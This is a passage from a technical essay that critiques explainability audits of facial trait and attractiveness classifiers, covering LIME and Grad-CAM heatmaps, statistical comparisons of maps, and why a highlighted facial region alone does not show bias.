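The first of the three face sets comes from Oosterhof and Todorov (2008), *The functional basis of face evaluation*. They generated 300 random faces with FaceGen, a program that builds new faces from a statistical model of laser-scanned real ones. All 300 are white, bald and neutral in expression, on a black background. Seventy-five students rated the faces from 1 to 9, with 29 rating trustworthiness, 25 dominance and 21 threat, though Steed and Caliskan write as if all 75 had judged every trait.

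The second set contains 1,875 faces that a computer model altered to look more or less of a trait. The method treats a face's shape as a list of 50 numbers, each of which describes a coordinated change across the whole face. Let $F$ be a table with one column of shape numbers for each of the 300 random faces, and let $r$ hold their ratings for one trait, measured from the average rating. The trait direction $t$ and the altered face $\alpha'$ are then

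$$t = F r, \qquad \hat t = \frac{t}{\lVert t \rVert}, \qquad \alpha' = \alpha + \delta\, \hat t$$

where $\alpha$ is the original face and $\delta$ sets how far to move it. Each entry of $t$ is large if that shape number rises and falls with the ratings. For example, take three faces with the shapes (1, 0.5), (0, −1) and (−1, 0.5) and the ratings 1, 0 and −1. The first entry of $t$ is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and the second is 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0, so $\hat t$ is (1, 0). Moving a face at (0.3, −0.8) by two units gives (2.3, −0.8). The second number stays the same because it had no relation to the ratings.

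When Oosterhof and Todorov exaggerated the trustworthiness direction, people saw angry faces at the low end and happy faces at the high end. The dominance direction ran from feminine, baby-faced shapes to masculine, mature ones. In *Validation of data-driven computational models of social perception of faces*, Todorov, Dotsch and colleagues validated models for all six of the traits that Steed and Caliskan used, plus threat. These models change both the face's shape and the skin's reflectance, which includes its pigmentation.

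Steed and Caliskan did not have human ratings for every altered face, so they used the intended shift $\delta$ as the label. Earlier tests had shown that people's impressions follow that shift on average, but a model that predicts these labels accurately has mainly learned to recover a setting in the program that made the faces. The directions also came from ratings of White faces, so they may not suit the East Asian and Black faces in the altered set. In *Race Distorts How Faces Seem (Un)trustworthy*, Klein, Lakshmi and colleagues built separate trustworthiness models for Black, White and East Asian faces.

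The third set contains photographs of 543 candidates in US elections between 1995 and 2008, with ratings of how competent they look.

### How well the models predicted impressions

Steed and Caliskan aligned and cropped each face and passed it through FaceNet, a face recognition network trained on ten million images of celebrities, to obtain an embedding of 128 numbers. For each trait, they then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees.

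In their first experiment, they mixed the altered and random faces, divided them into ten parts and predicted the trait scores in each part with a model trained on the other nine. In the second, they trained only on altered faces and tested only on random ones. The errors below are root mean square errors, measured in standard deviations of the trait score.

| Trait | Mixed faces: correlation | Mixed faces: error | Random faces: correlation | Random faces: error |
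|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.34 |
| Competence | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 1.52 |
| Dominance | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Extroversion | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| Likeability | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.35 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 1.45 |

Steed and Caliskan report an average correlation of 0.32 on random faces, which drops to about 0.23 without dominance. The errors look even worse. On standardised scores, predicting the average for every face gives an error of about 1.0, and all six models exceeded that. The dominance model's error is largely due to scale, since its predictions rank the faces fairly well and rescaling alone would cut the error to about 0.7.

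Altered faces make up 86 per cent of the mixed set, so the near-perfect results on it hide the failure on random faces. Steed and Caliskan also shuffled individual images before splitting them into training and test sets, although the altered images are all versions of just 75 original faces. A model tested on one version had therefore usually trained on several others of the same face. Their plot of the embeddings shows that versions of one face cluster together whatever the trait setting, so some of the accuracy may come from interpolating between versions of the same face. Keeping all versions of each face in the same set would have tested this.

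Disagreement among the raters can't explain the drop. The ratings of the random faces had a reliability of 0.84, so a perfect model could reach a correlation of about 0.92, the square root of 0.84. Steed and Caliskan report a similar drop for a model that Safra and colleagues had trained on some of the same altered faces. Its correlation for trustworthiness fell from 0.85 on altered faces to 0.22 on real ones.

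For LIME, Steed and Caliskan used a two-class version of the task, with classes such as "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy". The trustworthiness classifier was right on 95 per cent of altered faces but only 46 per cent of random ones. A version trained only on the random faces had 43 per cent accuracy. They describe the performance on random faces as no better than chance.

On the politicians, the competence model's scores did not correlate significantly with people's competence ratings. They also did not predict election winners at a significant level, with 45.7 per cent correct for governors and 67.9 per cent for senators. The missing correlation is the clearer failure, since the model was supposed to predict those ratings. The election result is weaker evidence because the percentages and p-values fit 16 correct out of 35 races for governors and 19 out of 28 for senators, and samples that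 small can only reveal large effects. The model's result for senators is also not far below that of human judgments, which had picked 68.6 per cent of winners for governors and 72.4 per cent for senators in the 2006 races. Steed and Caliskan also found a weak but significant correlation of 0.21 between the gap in two candidates' predicted competence and the gap in their votes.

### The LIME audit

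Steed and Caliskan ran LIME on every random face and every politician, with 300 superpixels and 5,000 masked images per face. On the random faces, the patches with the largest weights, positive or negative, clustered around the eyes, nose, cheekbones, mouth and upper lip. On some faces, especially lighter ones, they were scattered across the whole face but seldom fell on the background. The politicians' maps highlighted the mouth, cheekbones and eyes. Steed and Caliskan saw no difference between traits in how the weights were distributed.

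According to the captions, each heatmap is a plain average of LIME explanations, printed below the average of the photographs. There is one map for all faces and one for each predicted class. Steed and Caliskan aligned and cropped the photographs but do not report using landmarks to map the explanations onto a reference face. This probably matters little for the generated faces, which all look straight ahead, but the researchers note that the politicians' faces vary more in position.

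Blue marks patches that supported the predicted class, and red marks patches that opposed it. The map for all faces therefore has the cancellation problem that comes from always explaining the predicted class. The maps for the separate classes avoid this problem, so they are better for seeing which regions make a face score as trustworthy.

The published averages cover trustworthiness on random faces and competence on politicians. These maps differ in both trait and type of face, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the trait. The claim that all the traits have similar maps is based on visual inspection, without a numerical comparison. The paper also does not report the fill colour, the kernel width, how well the surrogates fit or how closely repeated runs agree.

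### A plausible map from an inaccurate model

LIME never uses the human ratings, so its heatmaps cannot show whether the classifier's outputs are right. Steed and Caliskan demonstrate this with two politicians. Their model rated a candidate for governor of Utah 2.27 standard deviations above average in competence, while people rated the same face 1.61 below. For a Senate candidate from New Mexico, the model and the raters agreed on 0.72 above average. LIME produced a list of important patches for each face, but a reader could not tell from the lists that the Utah prediction was off by nearly four standard deviations.

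An auditor should therefore measure the model's accuracy on the faces that will go into the heatmap before computing it. Accuracy on the developer's own test set is not enough, as the difference between 95 and 46 per cent shows. The test needs to cover each trait separately, keep all images of one person in either the training set or the test set, and compare the model's error with the error from always predicting the average. The reliability of the ratings sets an upper limit on the correlation between predictions and ratings.

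If a classifier fails this test, a faithful map can still show which regions affect its scores. This matters if a company uses the scores to rank job applicants, because the ranking affects them whether or not the scores match anyone's impressions. But the map can't be evidence of how people form impressions. The trustworthiness classifier failed to reproduce human judgments, so its maps give no reason to think people judge trustworthiness from the eyes or the upper lip.

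The dominance model is the exception, because it ranked the random faces reasonably well, so its map would have been the most interesting to publish. Explanations of the altered faces would also have been useful, because the classifiers succeeded on those faces. Comparing them with explanations of the random faces might have shown whether the classifiers had learned cues that exist only in altered images.

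The interpretation of the study also changed between versions. The abstract of the first version, *Machines Learn Appearance Bias in Face Recognition* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020), presented the model's higher accuracy on altered faces than on random ones as a similarity to human subjects. The final version treats the drop on random faces as a failure to generalise, and its full title describes the learned traits as "not predictive of appearance bias in the wild".

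### Why six traits might have the same map

Steed and Caliskan's explanation is that the computer model behind the altered faces isn't designed to manipulate particular features. This is true, but its directions still differ between traits. When Oosterhof and Todorov covered the eyes, nose and mouth, changes along the dominance direction still affected how mature a face looked, while changes along the trustworthiness direction did not. The outline of the face therefore matters more for dominance. In *Automatic Prediction of Facial Trait Judgments*, Rojas, Masip and colleagues (2011) studied the geometry of faces from the same random set. They linked attractiveness ratings mainly to the area around the eyes and extroversion ratings to the mouth. If the classifiers had learned these human cues, their maps should differ somewhat between traits.

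The classifiers may use different properties of the same regions, such as the corners of the mouth for trustworthiness and the size of the lips for extroversion. Editing one property at a time could test this, but Steed and Caliskan did not do so.

The six models may also be nearly identical because the traits are so closely related. In Oosterhof and Todorov's ratings of real faces, attractiveness and trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.79, so similar maps for those two would not be surprising. But trustworthiness and dominance had a correlation of only −0.17 on the random faces, which makes this a poor explanation for the similarity across all six. This can be checked by correlating each model's predictions with the ratings for every trait, as Keles and colleagues did. They also removed the part of one model's predictions that another model could explain, and measured what the remainder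 still predicted. If little remains for most pairs of traits, the similar maps probably reflect one shared impression. Steed and Caliskan report each model's correlation only with its own trait.

A third explanation is that all six models use the same FaceNet embedding. This is easiest to see for a linear trait model, whose score is $w \cdot e$, where $e$ is the embedding and $w$ its weights. If LIME explained each of the 128 numbers separately, patch $j$ would get a list of 128 attribution weights, $b_j$. Because LIME weights add up when outputs do, the patch's weight for the trait, apart from the small effect of the penalty, is

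$$\beta_j = w \cdot b_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |\beta_j| \le \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert b_j \rVert$$

A patch that barely changes the embedding cannot have a large weight for any trait. For example, suppose the embedding has only two numbers, and showing the eyes changes them by (0.3, 0.4) while showing the forehead changes them by (0.03, 0.04). If one trait model uses only the first number and another uses only the second, the eyes will still be ten times as bright as the forehead on both maps. Random forests don't follow this proportional pattern exactly, but a patch can still affect them only through the embedding.

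An auditor could test this by running LIME on the distance between the embeddings of the masked and original faces, which involves no trait. If that map also highlights the eyes, nose and mouth, FaceNet alone could produce the shared pattern. Refitting the random forests to shuffled ratings, one of the negative controls described above, would test the same idea. Steed and Caliskan's plot of the embeddings supports this explanation indirectly. It shows that FaceNet mainly separates individuals, but not which parts of the face the embedding depends on.

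Finally, the procedure may have produced the pattern. If Steed and Caliskan used the package's default fill, which barely changes uniform patches, the smooth skin of the generated faces would have received almost no weight. All six maps would then highlight the eyes and mouth, whatever the classifiers had learned. Repeating the analysis with a different fill and with randomised network weights would test for this, but Steed and Caliskan report neither check. The large number of masks reduces sampling noise but can't remove an error that is the same on every face.

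The embedding and the fill seem the most likely causes, because they would affect all six traits equally. Similar maps alone therefore don't show that the classifiers use the same facial features to predict the traits.

### The authors' conclusions and the limits of the study

Steed and Caliskan conclude that face recognition embeddings do not overlap enough with the features behind people's impressions, and that the features their models used on altered faces do not predict human judgments of random or real faces. They see the results as a further reason to doubt the practice of predicting subjective traits from appearance.

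The second conclusion follows from the accuracy figures and doesn't depend on the heatmaps. The first is more doubtful. Keles and colleagues also used face recognition embeddings, though from a different network, and their models significantly predicted ratings of the same 300 random faces. They had trained on photographs of real people and used a penalty to keep the models' weights small. Without the penalty, the average correlation across datasets fell from 0.55 to 0.24. Rojas and colleagues showed that the images themselves contain usable information. Using a description of the edges in each image, their best classifier separated faces rated high and low in trustworthiness with 91 per cent accuracy. They had dropped the faces with middling scores, which made their task easier than Steed and Caliskan's. Even so, the failure may have come from the altered training faces or the random forests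 rather than the FaceNet embedding.

Steed and Caliskan acknowledge that their generated faces have no hair, make-up or glasses, that 300 random faces and 75 originals may be too few, and that the raters were mostly white students at Princeton. They do not rule out that a model trained on more real faces, with a more representative group of raters, would learn human appearance bias.

For the later paper *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (2022), researchers collected more than a million judgments of over 30 attributes and combined them with a model that generates realistic faces. In Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Trustworthy Face*, Uddenberg, one of the researchers, compares the older artificial faces to "mannequin heads". The new model's accuracy approaches the level of agreement among human raters, and the paper's simulations suggest that fewer faces or fewer judgments would not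 have been enough. A heatmap for a model this accurate would be a better starting point for studying human impressions, although the embedding or the fill could still affect it.

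## Comparing maps between traits, groups and models

Steed and Caliskan judged by eye that their six traits had similar maps. To measure similarity, an auditor needs to calculate the distance between two maps and estimate how large that distance would be by chance. The photographs and settings must also match in everything except what the auditor is comparing. The same methods work for two traits, two groups of people or two classifiers, as long as all the explanations are aligned to the same reference face.

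### Subtraction, distance and clustering

The simplest comparison subtracts one averaged heatmap from the other at every pixel $p$ of the reference face:

$$D(p) = H_A(p) - H_B(p)$$

Manresa-Yee and colleagues compared expression classifiers trained on women with others trained on men. For each pair of maps, they printed one image of the absolute difference and two showing where each map exceeds the other. They multiplied all the values by three to make them visible, so the colours exaggerate the contrast. A colour scale in units of the classifier's output avoids this.

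When the weights are signed, a difference map should appear next to the two maps it was computed from. A difference of 0.2 at the mouth could mean that showing the mouth raises the score by 0.3 in one group and 0.1 in the other, or that it raises the score by 0.1 in one group and lowers it by 0.1 in the other.

Inspecting differences by eye becomes impractical with many maps, since 36 maps form 630 pairs. Gaya-Morey and colleagues reduced each pair to one number, the normalized correlation $c$, and used $1 - c$ as the distance:

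$$c = \frac{\sum_p H_A(p)\,H_B(p)}{\sqrt{\sum_p H_A(p)^2 \;\sum_p H_B(p)^2}}$$

The distance is 0 when two maps have the same pattern, even if one is twice as strong, so it complements subtraction but can't replace it.

This formula makes maps with a shared background level look very similar. Suppose one map has a value of 0.6 at the eyes and 0.4 at the nose, mouth and cheeks, and another has 0.6 at the mouth and 0.4 elsewhere. If the four regions have equal areas, $c$ is 0.95 and the distance is only 0.05, although the maps highlight different regions. Subtracting each map's mean first gives the Pearson correlation, which is −0.33 here, so the distance is 1.33. This version is usually better for positive-only maps. It should include only pixels on the face, because an empty background in both maps would raise the correlation.

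The auditor can estimate how large a distance chance produces by repeatedly splitting one group's faces into random halves and computing the distance between the two halves' maps. If the distance between two groups of the same size as these halves is no larger, there is no evidence that the groups' maps differ.

Clustering arranges many maps by similarity. Manresa-Yee and colleagues used Ward's method, which starts with each map as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. For clusters with $n_A$ and $n_B$ maps and average maps $m_A$ and $m_B$, the merger adds

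$$\frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_A + n_B}\, \lVert m_A - m_B \rVert^2$$

A tree diagram, or dendrogram, shows the order in which clusters merged and how far apart they were. Ward's formula assumes straight-line distances, and $1 - c$ is not a straight-line distance. Once each map is scaled to length 1, the straight-line distance between two maps is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, which is the value to give the software. The method produces a tree even from random maps, but repeating it on resampled people shows which clusters are stable.

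### Testing a difference

The saved table of region weights is enough to test whether a region's average weight differs between two groups of people:

$$t = \frac{\bar R_A - \bar R_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

$\bar R$ is a group's mean weight for the region, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of people. If the eyes' mean weight is 0.20 in one group of 200 people and 0.17 in another of the same size, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both, $t$ is 3 and the p-value is about 0.003. To compare two trait models on the same faces, the auditor should compute the difference in the region's weight for each face and test whether the mean difference is zero. This paired test is usually more sensitive because it removes variation between faces that affects both models.

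Testing many regions produces false alarms. With 19 independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 62 per cent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the differences it reports. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

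and reports the $k$ smallest. Take five regions with p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, and $q = 0.05$. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure reports three regions. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, compares every p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01 and reports only one.

Testing each pixel separately makes the problem much larger. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so about 2,500 would pass an uncorrected test at the 5 per cent level by chance. Because LIME gives all the pixels in a patch the same weight, these false positives form solid blobs that look like real differences. To account for this, the auditor can use a permutation test, which involves shuffling the group labels between people, recomputing $t$ at every pixel, and recording the largest absolute value. After 1,000 shuffles, a pixel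 counts as significant only if its absolute $t$ value under the original labels is larger than 95 per cent of the recorded values.

With a large sample, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the report should also give the size of the difference in units of the score. For claims about training, the sample size is the number of trained models. Testing a thousand faces can show that two particular networks differ, but it can't show that they differ because one was trained on women and the other on men. Showing that requires several networks of each kind, since retraining the same design also changes the map.

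### What has to match

Smaller groups have noisier averages, and noise lowers the correlation between maps. Suppose maps from separate samples of one group correlate at 0.95, and those from another group at 0.80. Even if the two groups have the same true pattern, their maps will correlate at only about $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.80} = 0.87$. Using the same number of faces from each group makes the comparison fairer, but auditors still need to compare maps from random halves of each group to see how much noise remains.

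Differences in pose or expression between groups can look like differences in how the classifier treats them. For example, suppose the mouth has a weight of 0.3 on smiling faces and 0 on others, for men and women alike. If 60 per cent of the women in the sample and 30 per cent of the men are smiling, the mouth's average weight is 0.18 for women and 0.09 for men. Comparing only smiling faces gives 0.3 for both.

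An auditor can control for pose, expression and score at once by pairing each photograph in one group with a similar one from the other and dropping those without a match. The resulting maps describe only the matched faces. If the classifier gives one group lower scores, matching on score also hides that disparity, so the auditor should publish the unmatched maps too.

All the LIME settings have to match too. Mixing explanation methods is worse than mixing settings. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024) compares Grad-CAM with the closely related Grad-CAM++ on the same photographs. For one network's "Attractive" predictions, the share of the heatmap that fell on the head was 95 per cent with Grad-CAM and 6 per cent with Grad-CAM++. The study counted blank maps as zero, which may explain part of the gap.

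### The explained class and class imbalance

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied how class imbalance in the training data affects a classifier. As a first step, they changed which class Grad-CAM explains. Their network predicts all 40 CelebA attributes at once. It computes a raw score $z$ for each attribute and predicts that the attribute is present if $z$ is above zero. Grad-CAM normally explains $z$, the evidence that the attribute is present, even when the network has predicted that it is absent. The researchers instead explained $|z|$, the evidence for whichever class the network predicted. On faces that the network classified as not smiling or not wearing glasses, the usual maps highlighted various unexpected places, while the new ones concentrated on the expected region.

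With LIME, the explanations for a binary classifier's two classes differ only in sign, so a signed map contains both. The choice of which class to explain matters far more for Grad-CAM and positive-only LIME maps, which discard the evidence against that class. If an auditor explains whichever class the model predicts, maps for two groups are comparable only within the same predicted class, such as faces predicted "Attractive" in both groups.

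The researchers mainly compared a network trained in the ordinary way with a balanced one, in which errors on an attribute's rarer class count for more. About 6.5 per cent of the photographs have the attribute "Rosy Cheeks", so in the balanced network each positive example counts about 14 times as much as a negative one. The table shows the share of the average Grad-CAM map that falls in the part of the image where the researchers expected to find the attribute. Because that area differs between attributes, the values are comparable only within a row.

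| Attribute | Labelled "yes" | Ordinary, predicted "yes" | Ordinary, predicted "no" | Balanced, predicted "yes" | Balanced, predicted "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 51% | 0.951 | 0.591 | 0.892 | 0.708 |
| High Cheekbones | 45% | 0.713 | 0.603 | 0.672 | 0.736 |
| Heavy Makeup | 38% | 0.619 | 0.242 | 0.683 | 0.590 |
| Rosy Cheeks | 6.5% | 0.563 | 0.002 | 0.571 | 0.405 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 0.710 | 0.001 | 0.770 | 0.571 |

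When an attribute was unbalanced, the ordinary network's maps for the common answer were blank or highlighted the corners of the image. Zhang and colleagues think the network uses the corners, which contain nothing informative, as a constant that favours the common answer. Balancing removed the corner activation and reduced the share of rosy cheeks the network missed from 36 to 4 per cent, but false alarms rose from 3 to 14 per cent.

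A blank map can be the correct explanation, though they regard the blank maps as a sign that the network ignores the common class. Suppose a glasses detector computes $z = -2 + 4 \cdot \text{glasses}$. On a face without glasses, every masked image scores −2, so LIME gives every patch a weight of zero and puts the −2 in the intercept. The detector works perfectly, but no part of that photograph contributes to the "no glasses" result.

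"Attractive" is nearly balanced in CelebA, but its maps for "no" still included the corners, which the researchers attribute to the unbalanced attributes in the same network. An auditor may find a stronger imbalance when a developer uses a high cut-off to turn ratings into classes, for example by labelling only the top tenth of faces attractive. The results come from one network design and only from frontal faces, which make up about half of the CelebA test set.

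### Expression classifiers trained on women, men or both

Manresa-Yee and colleagues trained the same network design on photographs of women, of men, and of both, to recognise six expressions. They tested each version on women and on men separately, which gave 36 averaged LIME maps. Accuracy was as follows, where guessing would give about 17 per cent:

| Training photographs | Tested on women | Tested on men | Tested on both |
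|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 51.98% | 42.86% | 47.61% |
| Men | 46.51% | 47.80% | 47.12% |
| Both | 54.84% | 52.73% | 53.83% |

The researchers attribute the advantage of mixed training to the balance between women and men. If the mixed set combined the other two, it was also about twice as large, which could explain part of the advantage.

One network was trained and tested on men and another on women. Subtracting the men's maps from the women's showed larger differences for happiness, disgust and surprise than for sadness, fear and anger. For happiness, both networks relied on the lower face, but the women's map was brighter there and the men's map also included the cheeks. For disgust, the women's map highlighted the mouth and chin, while the men's map highlighted the area between the mouth and the eyes, out to the temples. The surprise maps were similar overall, but the upper-middle face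 was brighter in the women's map.

The two maps in this subtraction differ in both their training and test photographs, so it cannot show which of these caused a difference. The clustering helps to separate the two effects. Most of the first mergers joined two maps that differed only in the sex of the people in the test photographs. The next mergers mostly grouped maps by expression. The exceptions were disgust in the network trained on men and surprise in the network trained on women. Expression therefore had the most influence on the map, followed by the training set, while the sex of the test faces had little.

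Similar maps did not mean similar performance. The network trained on women recognised 70 per cent of happy women but only 40 per cent of happy men, even though its happiness maps for the two groups are next to each other in the tree. An auditor who looked only at the maps would have missed this gap. The researchers warn that a network may use different features inside the same highlighted area, such as the presence or absence of a frown. The study has no significance tests and covers one network design and one collection of photographs.

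Gaya-Morey and colleagues held the expression constant and compared twelve network designs. Eleven had accuracies between 80 and 84 per cent, so any large differences between their maps were not due to accuracy. For four of the six expressions, the maps formed two main clusters, with the four shallow networks in one and the eight deeper ones in the other. The deeper networks' maps were also more alike than the shallow networks' maps. All the deeper networks but none of the shallow ones were pretrained on general photographs, so the study can't separate the effect of depth from that of pretraining. Closely related designs, such as VGG16 and VGG19, had very similar maps. An auditor comparing two companies' trait classifiers may therefore find similar maps because both started from the same public network.

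### Attractiveness audits with XRAI and Grad-CAM

In *Is facial beauty in the eyes?*, Ibrahim, Ugail and Ugail (2025) measured the importance of facial regions in three ways, using networks trained on SCUT-FBP5500 and another collection, MEBeauty. First, they used XRAI, a gradient-based method that ranks areas of an image, and added up its scores within predefined facial regions. Second, they disrupted one region at a time across the dataset and measured how much worse the predictions became. Third, they trained a separate network on each region alone. The rankings differed slightly, but the eyes and nose were important in all three.

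These measurements can disagree without any of them being wrong. If the eyes and eyebrows carry the same information, a network given only one of them will do well. Disrupting either one will barely affect a network given the whole face, because it can use the other. The separate networks show what information a region contains, and only the other two methods show what the full-face network uses. The methods agree in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, which is stronger evidence that the eyes and nose matter than a single heatmap would be.

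Sano and colleagues used Grad-CAM on models of attractiveness, dominance and sexual dimorphism. They fitted separate models to men's and women's ratings, and to male and female faces. The attractiveness maps highlighted the eyes and eyebrows in all four cases. For male faces, they also highlighted the nose, mouth and chin. For female faces, they also highlighted the mouth and the area under the nose when the raters were men, and the tip of the nose when the raters were women. The dominance maps emphasized the eyebrows and brow ridge more.

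The models behind these maps were not very accurate on new images. In cross-validation, the attractiveness models' predictions had average correlations of 0.43 to 0.68 with the ratings. Sano and colleagues then retrained each model on all 200 of its images, five altered versions of each of 40 faces, and explained its predictions for those same images. These predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings, so the maps may partly show what the models had memorised. Sano and colleagues also tested each pixel against zero and corrected for the false discovery rate. Grad-CAM has no negative values, so almost any pixel that is regularly above zero will pass that test, and the test cannot show that the eyes matter more than the cheeks.

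In *FairViT-GAN*, Boukhari compared high-rated and low-rated faces using a model with two branches. Grad-CAM on one branch highlighted the eyes, the bridge of the nose and the lips of high-rated faces, but blemishes and shadows on low-rated ones. Attention rollout, which combines the network's internal attention weights, produced more diffuse maps for the other branch. These maps covered the jawline, cheeks and skin of high-rated faces. Boukhari interprets the maps for low-rated faces as a response to asymmetry, but attention rollout gives little support to that interpretation because it does not measure whether a region raises or lowers the score.

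Boukhari concludes that the model does not rely on spurious correlations, although shadows are a property of the photograph, not the person. The published illustration has only two high-rated and two low-rated faces, which is too few because individual maps vary a lot. For example, Sarridis and colleagues show six Grad-CAM maps from a gender classifier, and the maps do not consistently highlight the mouth even though the classifier relies on lipstick.

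These audits disagree about when the eyes matter. Ibrahim and colleagues found them important across two whole datasets, while Boukhari describes them as prominent only on highly rated faces. In *A computational approach to investigating facial attractiveness factors using geometric morphometric analysis*, the heatmaps for male faces covered the eyes, eyebrows, mouth and chin, and the emphasis on the eyes was strongest for highly rated female faces. Part of the disagreement may arise because Grad-CAM doesn't show negative values. If attractive eyes raise the score and unattractive eyes lower it by the same amount, Grad-CAM will highlight only the attractive eyes. Signed LIME maps of one model, averaged separately for low, middle and high scores, would test this explanation.

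### Comparison with human viewers

Sano and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of 35 people, nearly all Japanese and about 21 years old on average, as they judged the same kinds of faces. Each face stayed on the screen for five seconds. For all three traits, people mostly looked at the eyes, nose and mouth. Per-pixel tests corrected for the false discovery rate showed smaller differences. For example, when judging attractiveness, men looked more at the nose and mouth, and women more at the eyes and eyebrows.

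To compare gaze with Grad-CAM, the researchers scaled each map to add up to 1 and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_p P(p) \log \frac{P(p)}{Q(p)}$$

which is 0 for identical maps. They obtained values from 9.85 to 22.54, whereas models built to predict gaze can get below 1. The maps clearly differ, but the exact values mean little, because they depend heavily on pixels where one map is almost zero. Suppose that gaze falls half on the eyes and half on the mouth, while the heatmap lies almost entirely on the eyes. If the software gives the mouth a value of one millionth to avoid dividing by zero, the divergence is 6.2. With $10^{-16}$ instead, it is 17.7. The researchers also compared gaze and Grad-CAM by facial region, which avoids this problem, and found no significant correlation.

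Human gaze can't serve as the correct answer for a heatmap, because looking at a region is different from using it to judge a face. People look at eyes partly because eyes attract attention, whatever they are judging, and they can notice the shape of a jaw or an eyebrow without looking straight at it. Training makes a classifier sensitive to the regions where differences between faces help to predict the ratings. If every face in a set had identical eyes, people would probably still look at them, but a classifier could learn nothing from them. Agreement between a heatmap and gaze data shows only that the classifier is sensitive to areas people look at.

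Expert descriptions have a similar limitation. Gaya-Morey and colleagues compared their expression maps with masks based on Ekman and Friesen's account of the facial movements in each expression. The overlap, measured as the area common to the map and the mask divided by the area covered by either, averaged 0.25 and reached 0.31 for the best network. They conclude that the networks focus on different regions from people, but the masks show which parts of the face move, not which parts people use to recognise the expression. The overlap also depends on the size of the areas. If a mask and a highlighted area each cover 40 per cent of the image, placing them at random gives an overlap of about 0.25.

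Human judgments of isolated facial parts are a better comparison, because they show how much information people can get from each part. *The Crucial Role of the Eyes in Predicting Facial Attractiveness from Parts* compares the attractiveness of whole faces with predictions from single parts. Predictions from the eyes explained 55 per cent of the variance, those from the nose 20 per cent and those from the mouth 12 per cent, while the forehead explained practically none. All four together explained 71 per cent. These results can be compared with those of Ibrahim and colleagues' single-region networks, which also use one part at a time. Both support the importance of the eyes, but people found the nose much less informative than the eyes. An auditor could give the same cropped regions to people and to networks and check whether the two rankings agree.

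## Why a highlighted region is not by itself evidence of bias

Suppose an audit of a competence classifier finds the largest attribution weights on the cheekbones, and the result passes every check described above. The model may be biased because it relies on cheekbones, but showing this requires several facts that a heatmap does not provide.

This reasoning works better for models that use tables of named facts. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) gives the example of a refused home loan and argues that if LIME or SHAP shows that the applicant's gender contributed most to the refusal, this "reveals a clear bias". That explanation identifies the property the model used, whereas "cheekbones" identifies only a place on the face, where a classifier could be using bone structure, blusher, skin tone or a shadow.

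### From region to bias

Before concluding from highlighted cheekbones that a classifier is biased, an auditor has to establish which property of the cheekbones the classifier uses, whether that property differs between groups, whether using it is unjustified for the task, and whether the groups receive different scores, decisions or errors.

Even researchers who know their classifier well often can't tell which property of a highlighted region it uses. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) asked why gender classifiers make more mistakes on darker-skinned women. For each photograph, they searched for a small part of the image that was enough to produce the same classification. The average result highlighted the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, and the nose and forehead for men. They suggest that differences in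 lip, eye and cheek structure between ethnic groups cause the unequal accuracy. They also suggest that the classifier learned to associate make-up with women because its training photographs showed celebrities. The highlighted regions are compatible with both explanations.

A classifier can also use two properties of the same region. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) describes a smile classifier that responded to both high cheekbones and red cheeks. The researchers noticed this in photographs their method had altered to change the prediction, then tested it on a real face with high cheekbones. The classifier wrongly labelled the person as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. A heatmap would probably highlight the cheeks whether the classifier was responding to the person's bone structure or to removable make-up.

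Whether a property affects groups differently depends on how common or pronounced it is in each group. Suppose that a trait classifier's score is a weighted sum of measurable properties $p_k$, such as the prominence of the cheekbones, with weights $w_k$. The difference between the average scores of groups A and B is then

$$\bar s_A - \bar s_B = \sum_k w_k\,(\bar p_{k,A} - \bar p_{k,B})$$

A bright region suggests that some property there has a large $w_k$, but it doesn't show the difference between group averages in brackets. If cheekbone prominence has a weight of 0.5 and the same average in both groups, it adds nothing to the gap. If the averages differ by 0.4, it adds 0.2, but another property, such as jaw width, could subtract 0.2 and leave the groups with equal scores. Muthukumar and colleagues cite measurements showing that the cheekbones and lips of women of European and African descent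 differ on average, so bone structure could contribute to the gap. For dimples or blusher, an auditor would need to collect data on whether the groups differ.

Whether the use of a property is justified depends on what the classifier is for, but even when a disparity is clearly unjustified, its origin matters. *From explaining to diagnosing* distinguishes bias that a decision system produces from social inequality that the system reflects, because developers can repair a faulty system but inequality requires social action. A heatmap looks the same whether the classifier learned a preference for one group's faces from its raters or acquired it through a developer's mistake.

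A heatmap contains no outcomes, so it can at most help to explain a group disparity that the auditor has measured separately. *Beyond XAI* (2023) compares the practice of checking which features a model uses to "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair if it ignores group membership. This idea is weak because other features can carry the same information about group membership, as they nearly always do in a photograph of a face.

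### Same map, different selection rates

Two imaginary classifiers select people for interviews from groups A and B, which have 100 people each. Both classifiers use only the cheeks, which form a single patch. One selects anyone with dimples, which means 50 people from each group. The other selects anyone whose cheeks are brighter than a certain level, which means 70 people from group A and 30 from group B.

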